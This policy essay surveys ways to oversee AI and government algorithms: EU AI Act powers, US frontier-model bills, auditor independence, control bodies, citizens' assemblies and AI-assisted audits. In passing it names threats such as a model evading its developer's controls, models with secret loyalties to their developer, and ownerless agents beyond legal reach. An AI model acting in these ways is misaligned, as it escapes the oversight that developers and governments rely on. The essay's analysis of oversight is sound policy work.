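The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can require documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to source code and order the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

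The Act's strictest duties apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER text. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the European system is closest to FRONTIER, but unlike FRONTIER it is in force.

The Commission has better legal access than any American body, but it may still not know when to use it. Developers of these models must report serious incidents, and LawAI argues that this duty depends on how the definition of an incident is read. A narrow reading may have contributed to the gaps in OpenAI's reporting. LawAI recommends reading the definition in light of the rule's purpose and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily. The Commission could publish such a reading as guidance, which would be much quicker than amending the Act.

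Speed is the other doubt, given how long the Commission took to fine X.

### Promises, courts or licences

Supporters of voluntary commitments have a good argument that these can take effect faster than legislation. The Accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors within about three months, and Congress could hardly have created an agency in that time. Rules may also go out of date. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

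Standards can be flexible without being voluntary, since a statute can require an audit and let a regulator update what the audit covers. Voluntary schemes also cover only the companies that agree to join. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) favors independent monitors inside AI companies but argues that only legislation can make every company accept them.

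Another approach would let companies release a model unless the government persuades a judge to stop it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, circulated a draft bill in Congress that would require the government to prove its case in court (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Politico published the draft in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

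A president who could stop a model without giving reasons could punish a developer for criticising him. The reports about the Commerce Department's testing centre make that worry harder to dismiss. Judges would protect companies from this danger because they would have to hear both sides and explain their decisions.

But the draft puts the burden of proof on the government, whose lawyers would have to use evidence held by the developer to show that a disaster was imminent. The July break-in would have been a difficult case because they would have had to persuade a judge that the next one would be vastly worse. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the draft.

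Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which must show that its model is acceptable and risks losing its licence if it withholds a test result. This is the best argument for the MONITOR Act, and it suits an industry in which developers know much more than their overseers. However, licensing delays good models as well as bad ones, and it gives the government even more opportunity to favour some developers over others.

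A licence is also only as good as the people who examine the application. In a critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a check before release binds only in proportion to the testing centre's capacity. The necessary capacity may be smaller than it sounds, since the institute counts roughly five frontier developers. Suppose each releases six models a year and ten evaluators spend 30 working days on each model:

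5 × 6 × 10 × 30 = 9,000 working days.

The work would take about 41 full-time evaluators, each working 220 days a year. They would be hard to recruit given what AI companies pay, and testing every internal version would require many more. Still, an office of 41 evaluators would be small compared with most market regulators.

An emergency power could let the commerce secretary halt a model at once, but the order could lapse after, say, fourteen days unless a judge confirmed it. The government could then act before it had full proof, and a company with a safe model would lose two weeks.

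### The auditor's five customers

The Accord, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act all rely on outside auditors or verifiers. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay them, provided the fee does not depend on the results. As with the EU's platform audits, a company could still respond to an unfavorable report by hiring someone else the next year.

The pressure to keep clients is probably worse for auditors of frontier AI than for ordinary accounting firms. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, but an auditor that specialises in frontier models has about five possible customers in the United States. If it loses one, it may lose a fifth of its market, and the other developers will hear why.

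Control over the auditor's access may matter even more than the fee. A developer can give an honest auditor two weeks with the finished product, all safeguards switched on, and receive an accurate report that misses the problem. The auditor would learn much more from the logs of what the company's agents did internally, which are the obvious place to start after July, and from the company's own test results and a version of the product without safeguards.

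Government evaluators would not depend on the developer's money. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with so few developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. But evaluators who work inside a company every day may grow too sympathetic to it. Rotating them between companies would help prevent this. They would also need protection from political pressure, so Congress could require the testing centre to send its findings to the relevant committees and the White House at the same time.

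If private auditors do the work, the regulator could choose them and charge the developer for it. The law could list what the auditors may see, and they could report serious dangers directly to the government. Anthropic's draft already includes a version of this reporting, giving evaluators who find an imminent risk 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

The six signatories of the Accord could improve their arrangement without waiting for a law. When they name their auditors at the end of December, they could also publish what each auditor is allowed to see, when its first report is due and who outside the company will read it.

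## Proposals for new overseers and better-equipped ones

Most of the overseers in these cases had only some of what they needed. Australia's Ombudsman obtained the crucial legal advice about Robodebt but had no power to stop the scheme. The Dutch Court of Audit can inspect any government algorithm but cannot order an agency to switch one off. Several scholars want to fill such gaps by creating new kinds of overseer or giving existing ones their own AI. Their proposals are mostly arguments about design and have had little testing.

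### A branch of government for control

Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Republic of China, wanted a constitution with five powers instead of the usual three. One, the power of control, would belong to a separate body that could audit the government, censure or impeach officials and impose corrections. The idea came from imperial China, whose rulers had to supervise a large and scattered bureaucracy. Sun did not want the legislature to do this work because it might impeach and censure too often when the president's opponents controlled it, and never when his supporters did. Taiwan has adopted part of this model.

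*Beyond Individual Accountability*, a 2024 conference paper by Bogiatzis-Gibbons, applies the idea to AI that governments use. A control body could stop an agency from using a system, restrict where it is used or require changes to its development, within limits set by law. The legislature would first have to authorise the system specifically, because he thinks agencies should not be able to acquire predictive software as casually as a word processor. The agency would also have to publish the system's purpose, abilities and data sources without waiting for a request. He would allow some secrecy about surveillance, but not about the existence of a whole system.

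With these powers, the Ombudsman could have told the Australian government in April 2017, before most of the reviews had taken place, to stop averaging incomes until a court had ruled on the practice. Unless the law also let it suspend a rule, a control body could have done less about aged care, where the rules themselves removed the assessors' discretion.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that few countries will rewrite their constitutions for this. His more modest proposal is an agency whose board the legislature appoints, with seats for a range of affected groups and members who can be dismissed only for good cause. But in Britain or Australia, the government usually controls the lower house, so it would in effect choose its own overseers, which is close to what Sun feared. Requiring the opposition's consent to appointments would help prevent this.

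In the United States, the main difficulty is now protecting overseers from dismissal. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling that Congress can no longer shield the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. Congress could put a control body in its own branch, beside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for it, but the executive would probably contest any orders the body gave. An American control body might have to find faults and ask a judge to act on them.

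Courts would also be the main check on a control body elsewhere, since an agency could appeal against its orders. But courts would not protect the public from a board that shared the legislature's mistakes. The Dutch parliament of 2013, for example, was so keen to stop fraud that it might well have appointed people who felt the same way.

### What citizens' assemblies would decide

A control body enforces rules, but someone must first decide which uses of AI to allow, including uses by private companies. Bogiatzis-Gibbons would give much of that work to citizens' assemblies. A national assembly would set the broad purposes for which people may use AI, and a successor would meet periodically to consider whether new technology had changed the question. Other assemblies would write rules for particular fields. One for aged care might include older people, care-home managers and staff, people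 who look after relatives at home, and software companies.

The members might decide whether software may set a frail person's budget when no human can change the result, a question carers know at least as much about as programmers do. They would not choose training data or accuracy measures. Whoever gives the members facts could still steer them, so he suggests a secretariat drawn from several disciplines, or experts who face hostile questioning. He also admits that some groups may not want to take part, and that children and some vulnerable adults would need others to speak for them.

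Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants the assemblies' decisions to be binding, because officials can dispose of complaints by holding consultations that have no power. But voters cannot remove people chosen by lot. He would limit this problem by setting the assemblies' mandate in statute and not letting the national one sit continuously, so that it did not compete with parliament. It would be safer to require parliament to vote on an assembly's rules within a fixed time and explain any refusal. Members of parliament would then still answer for the law, but they could not quietly shelve a proposal they disliked. Bogiatzis-Gibbons leaves the methods of selection and voting open and does not examine how well real assemblies have worked.

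### Making agencies easier to examine

Caputo, of Johns Hopkins University, is more concerned with how little time overseers have. Governments need experts for complicated problems, but judges and legislators struggle to follow the experts' work. During deliberations over an air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts therefore tend to check whether an agency followed the right steps, and the steps have multiplied. Changing one number, the American limit on fine particles in the air, recently took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

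American federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and class 445 of them as "high-impact". Caputo thinks overseers could use AI too, to understand agencies' decisions and examine their software. He proposes three changes to administrative law to support this.

Each agency would keep a *Model and System Dossier* for any AI it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would record the system's data, its error rates for different groups, every significant change, and the official responsible. It would also record how often human reviewers depart from the system's advice and what the supplier refuses to disclose. The dossier would be part of the record a court reviews, so a claimant could use poor testing as grounds for a challenge.

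An agency would also have to give notice when it changed a model in a way that matters. Suppose it retrains a model that assesses disability claims. The model still recommends approving 40% of them, but it now relies on medical evidence instead of work history. The agency has in substance amended its rule, though the approval rate doesn't show it, and people who send the old kind of evidence will lose.

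The third change is *deference to audit*. A judge would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier and had tested and monitored the system, and an independent auditor had verified this. A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw. The auditors would include a unit inside the agency, outside bodies such as GAO, and a central office for the systems with the greatest effect on people.

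This gives agencies a strong reason to test their systems, which South Wales Police would have benefited from before they began scanning faces. But judges might defer to an audit that addressed the wrong question. Australia's health department had outside experts review the data from its aged care trials but did not ask them whether the software could replace a human decision-maker. A judge should have to establish what an audit covered before relying on it.

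Caputo accepts that his scheme could become another layer of paperwork. He says it will work only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the AI systems, as it might if one audit covered thousands of decisions.

### From a legislator's question to a checked answer

Caputo would also give congressional staff a tool for asking questions about an agency's records in ordinary language. He has in mind the records behind new regulations, but a similar tool could work on individual decisions. For example, a member of parliament might ask how many people the hypothetical agency that decides 10,000 benefit claims a week refused last year because the address register showed a second adult, and how many of those refusals were wrong.

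An analyst in parliament's audit office gives the question to a language model, which writes a search of the agency's records. The analyst corrects the search, runs it and finds 31,200 refusals. She draws 385 at random and has the model compare each with evidence from outside the register, such as tenancy agreements. The model marks 40 as wrong.

She does not report that figure yet. Her colleagues read those 40 files and agree about 36. They also read a random 115 of the 345 files that the model passed, and find seven wrong refusals among them. If the other files it passed are similar, the model missed about 21 altogether, so the estimate is

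36 + 7 × (345 / 115) = 57 wrong refusals in 385, or about 15%.

The model alone would have given a rate of 10%. Across all 31,200 refusals, 15% means about 4,600 people, with a plausible range of roughly 3,100 to 6,100. The staff have read 155 files instead of 385, and they know how far to trust their tool. The agency then gets a week to dispute individual files before the staff send the answer and the method to the member.

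The agency could defeat this at almost every step because overseers depend on records and, as Caputo notes, agencies mostly control how those records are produced.

| Step | How the agency's control of data could defeat it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Find the refusals | The records give "household income above limit" and omit the register match | A law that lists what the software must record |
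| Count them | The agency supplies an incomplete copy | A comparison with the number of refusal letters sent |
| Draw the sample | The agency chooses the files | The audit office draws them from its own copy |
| Judge each file | The file contains nothing except the outdated register entry | Calls to some of the claimants and landlords |
| Report the answer | The agency keeps asking for more time | A deadline, after which the office publishes |

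The fourth step is the easiest to overlook. If the register is the only evidence of who lives in a flat, even a perfect model will confirm every mistake the register caused. Sending each record to an outside store as the software makes the decision, as brokers do when they report to the Consolidated Audit Trail, would stop an agency from deleting records later. It would not supply a fact that nobody collected, so someone in the audit office still has to find it out by telephone.

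### Errors that the operator and overseer share

In 2023, researchers had language models summarise public comments on a policy question from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American federal agency. The models often introduced subtle but significant changes of meaning, according to Lazar and Manuali (2024) in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. Models have improved enormously since, so the test is a poor guide to current error rates, but it is more useful for showing what errors to look for. Lazar and Manuali add that some common scoring methods count overlapping words and might hardly penalise a summary that left out the word "not".

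They also cite evidence that models summarise common points well but miss rare ones. Overseers often need the rare ones, such as the one letter in thousands in which a tenant reports that everyone in the building has lost their benefits.

Caputo replies that invented answers have become steadily less common, and that critics should compare them with the mistakes people make. That is fair, but he cites a study of hospital discharge summaries as evidence that current models can explain a benefit refusal from the case file. An audit office should test its tool on its own files, as the analyst did, and publish the result.

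There is a reason to demand more of a model than of a clerk. Clerks make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas a flaw in one model recurs wherever anyone uses it. This matters most if the overseer and the operator use the same one. Suppose an agency's model wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 claims, and the overseer's model normally misses a tenth of such errors. If the two models' errors are unrelated, 50 wrong refusals go unnoticed. If half of the 500 come from a flaw that both models have, the overseer's model misses all of those and a tenth of the rest:

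250 + 0.1 × 250 = 275.

Buying from a different supplier should reduce the overlap, though two companies may have trained their models on much of the same text. People who read files at random, including files that both models passed, may find the shared flaw. The audit office can also plant known errors, as Green and Laux propose that agencies do to test human reviewers.

Caputo also expects some suppliers to hide their systems' limits behind trade secrets and to make switching expensive. He recommends contracts that include rights to inspect a system and to move to another supplier, and publicly developed systems for the most important work. An overseer can also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where the developer cannot alter or withdraw it. Such a model may be less capable than the best commercial one, but some tasks, such as comparing a tenancy agreement with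 a refusal letter, do not need the most capable model.

Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, object to answering automation with more automation, warning that adding layers of algorithmic controllers leaves people less and less room to act. They agree that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, act too fast for occasional manual checks, and they would keep some automated monitoring. But they want people to lead audits, and they want a record of the objectives humans give each agent, so that responsibility can be traced to a person.

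Caputo's best reply is that without automated review there is often no review at all. The two positions are compatible in practice, because software can scan every decision an agency makes while people choose what to look for, read some of the files and decide what happens to the agency.

### Should language models stay out of democratic decisions?

Lazar and Manuali argue, on more basic grounds, that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions. Their objection rests largely on what is owed to the people who lose such decisions. They reviewed projects in which models summarised opinions, combined them into a compromise, predicted how individuals would vote, or chaired discussions.

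Someone on the losing side of a 60–40 vote can see how the votes were counted, which is a reason to accept the result. If a model reads everyone's opinions and writes the compromise, the losers cannot inspect the method or be sure that nobody manipulated it, and running it again may produce a different answer. In one experiment, 84% of participants said that a model-generated statement captured their view on abortion policy excellently or exceptionally. That is a high share, but the other 16% would have little reason to accept a law made this way. People who let a model vote for them also lose the chance to change their minds by arguing with people who disagree.

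This is a good argument against letting a model decide what a citizens' assembly has concluded. It doesn't apply to the analyst's query, which helps establish what an agency did and leaves the judgement to people who can check it. Lazar and Manuali themselves think language models could help the public find information and hold leaders to account.

Public consultations are a harder case. Models could summarise the responses if the summaries were accurate, but a committee that reads only the summary will consider only what the model included. Parliament could publish the responses beside the summary and show each respondent how the model had classified their response. A group whose objection was left out of the summary could then complain before the vote.

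### AI as a fourth centre of power

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that regulators misunderstand advanced AI by treating it as another product or platform. They propose treating some systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses, because AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and select what people read, with little human involvement. The proposal is based on what the systems do, and they do not argue that AI is conscious or should have legal personality.

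One proposal draws on James Madison, who helped design the American constitution so that rival centres of power would restrain each other. A city that wanted to use software to score benefit claims would first publish an impact assessment, and the local community could refuse the system. If the community accepted it, officials could override the software's results, and permission to use it would expire unless the city renewed it. A national body could subpoena records and impose penalties. AI would be barred entirely from some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims.

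The expiry date may be the most useful of these. If Australia's aged care tool had needed renewal after a year, the government would have had to defend it on a date set in advance, without families having to campaign for a hearing. The local veto is more doubtful, because a town could use it to block software that treated applicants more fairly than its own officials did.

None of these measures depends on calling AI an actor. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that the label reveals how much power has moved overall, which separate laws on privacy, product safety and platforms miss. But it can also hide the people responsible. They describe how a British algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools in 2020, and observe that an algorithm can't explain itself or promise to reform. Ministers could do both, and they abandoned the algorithm. Treating AI as a fourth actor could have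 let the officials behind Robodebt shift some of the blame onto it.

The balance of power among the four is also less clear than the constitutional comparison suggests. The article lists ways each actor can check the others. For example, people can refuse to use AI, the state can ban it, and companies can limit its abilities. But the entries for AI's effect on the others include misinformation and lost jobs, which are harms rather than checks anyone would want to preserve. The article also leaves open who should be liable when a system causes harm, and it says governments should intervene when power becomes too concentrated but doesn't specify a threshold.

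### Comparable AI for ministers and their critics

*The Digital Gorilla* proposes, among other measures, public AI infrastructure so that the state and citizens do not depend entirely on companies. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made a related suggestion in an interview with the podcast host Qureshi, recorded in December 2025. She would like several branches of government to have the best AI systems. Checks and balances developed over centuries among people who worked at human speed, and she doubts that they will automatically carry over to AI. A ministry with thousands of AI agents could produce regulations and contracts faster than a committee with six staff could read them.

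In a parliamentary system the opposition would need its own access, for the same reason Weber wanted a minority to be able to start an inquiry. Parliament could buy computing time, give each party a share and keep the parties' questions secret from ministers. Its auditors would check that the shares were fair.

Giving overseers the same model as the government would not make the two sides equal, because a ministry might run a hundred times as many copies. The overseers' budget would have to rise with the government's spending on AI. Overseers would also need access to agencies' records. Without it, an opposition party with an excellent model could only analyse what ministers had chosen to publish. Party staff should not read people's medical histories, however, so the audit office would have to run their searches on the files and return only the totals.

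Hadshar and Qureshi also note that government supervision of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for a government to abuse AI. Inspectors could check models for secret loyalties to their developer, which would protect the state from the company. But they could also remove a feature that lets the company disable its system if a government misuses it. Similarly, a tool that helps citizens organise could also help people plan a coup.

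These trade-offs are a good reason to avoid one powerful AI inspectorate with access to everything. A single captured office does less damage if parliament, the courts and the auditors use different suppliers and can examine one another's work. Laux wanted several technically competent overseers for much the same reason.

### If governments no longer need people

All these proposals assume that governments will keep obeying their overseers. A more pessimistic argument is that institutions respond to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, that need declines, and institutions may keep their democratic form while responding less to what people want.

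In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar describes how this could happen in the United States without a coup. Elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Few people have jobs, so candidates compete on what the state will hand out. People grow richer and mostly accept the arrangement, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

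The cases above show part of this mechanism. Overseers learned of Robodebt's illegality and the Dutch benefits scandal partly because lawyers inside government had written down their objections. A minister who replaced those lawyers with compliant software might never receive such a memo, and a later inquiry would have no memo to find. Large abuses have also needed many people to carry them out, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist.

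The argument is a forecast, and Hadshar does not think the outcome is inevitable. Many people still have a little power each, and AI might help them coordinate better. People can also put pressure on a government without withdrawing their labour. Australia's aged care minister made concessions because of families, senators and an Ombudsman, although most of the applicants had retired long ago. Those methods still depend on fair elections and on officials who carry out court orders, which is a reason to strengthen overseers while governments still need people's cooperation. A legislature could, for instance, require a named official to approve any new use of force or large-scale debt collection, and protect officials who refuse. It could also make agencies keep the legal advice that their AI systems produce, including drafts that ministers disliked.

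### Can democracies restrain concentrated wealth?

Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that it is a mistake to expect democracies to control economic power. He points out that law has often protected arbitrary power. English law did not treat rape within marriage as a crime until the 1990s, and constitutions such as the American one give everyone a vote but place private property largely beyond voters' control. In his view, democracies that fail to control economic power are working as designed, and AI belongs to some of the most powerful owners.

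He adds that autonomous AI is becoming a kind of power that cannot be classed as legal or illegal. A program is not a legal person, has no intentions that a court would recognise and does not fear punishment, so applying the law to it would be pointless.

Veitch considers the objection that the law on AI could change, as the law on marriage eventually did. He replies that controlling AI would mean giving up the foundations of a capitalist economy, including property and individual legal personality. This goes too far, because the antitrust policy of Franklin Roosevelt's government limited what owners could do with their property without abolishing it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point to that policy, which aimed to stop private companies from gaining something like sovereign control over essential infrastructure.

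His example of the horse also does little to support his argument. A horse does not need to understand the law, because a court can make its owner pay for the damage it causes. The SEC dealt with Knight Capital's runaway program in the same way, by penalising the firm for breaking a rule that already required brokers to limit what their software could do.

He is more convincing about how unequal the contest between companies and governments can be. Companies can move across borders more easily than regulators can follow them, and governments hesitate to confront firms whose software they depend on. Europe needed more than two years to get promises from X about a searchable archive and access for researchers, and the US Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI. These failures are serious, but they do not show that democracies can never succeed.

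A system with no owner would be the hardest for the law to handle. Veitch cites work on AI agents that can manage their own money and run on blockchains, which are networks of computers that no single company controls. A court might find nobody to fine for what such an agent did. The agent would still need computers, electricity and somebody willing to accept its payments, so legislators could place duties on the people who supply it or accept its money, as long as enough countries did the same.
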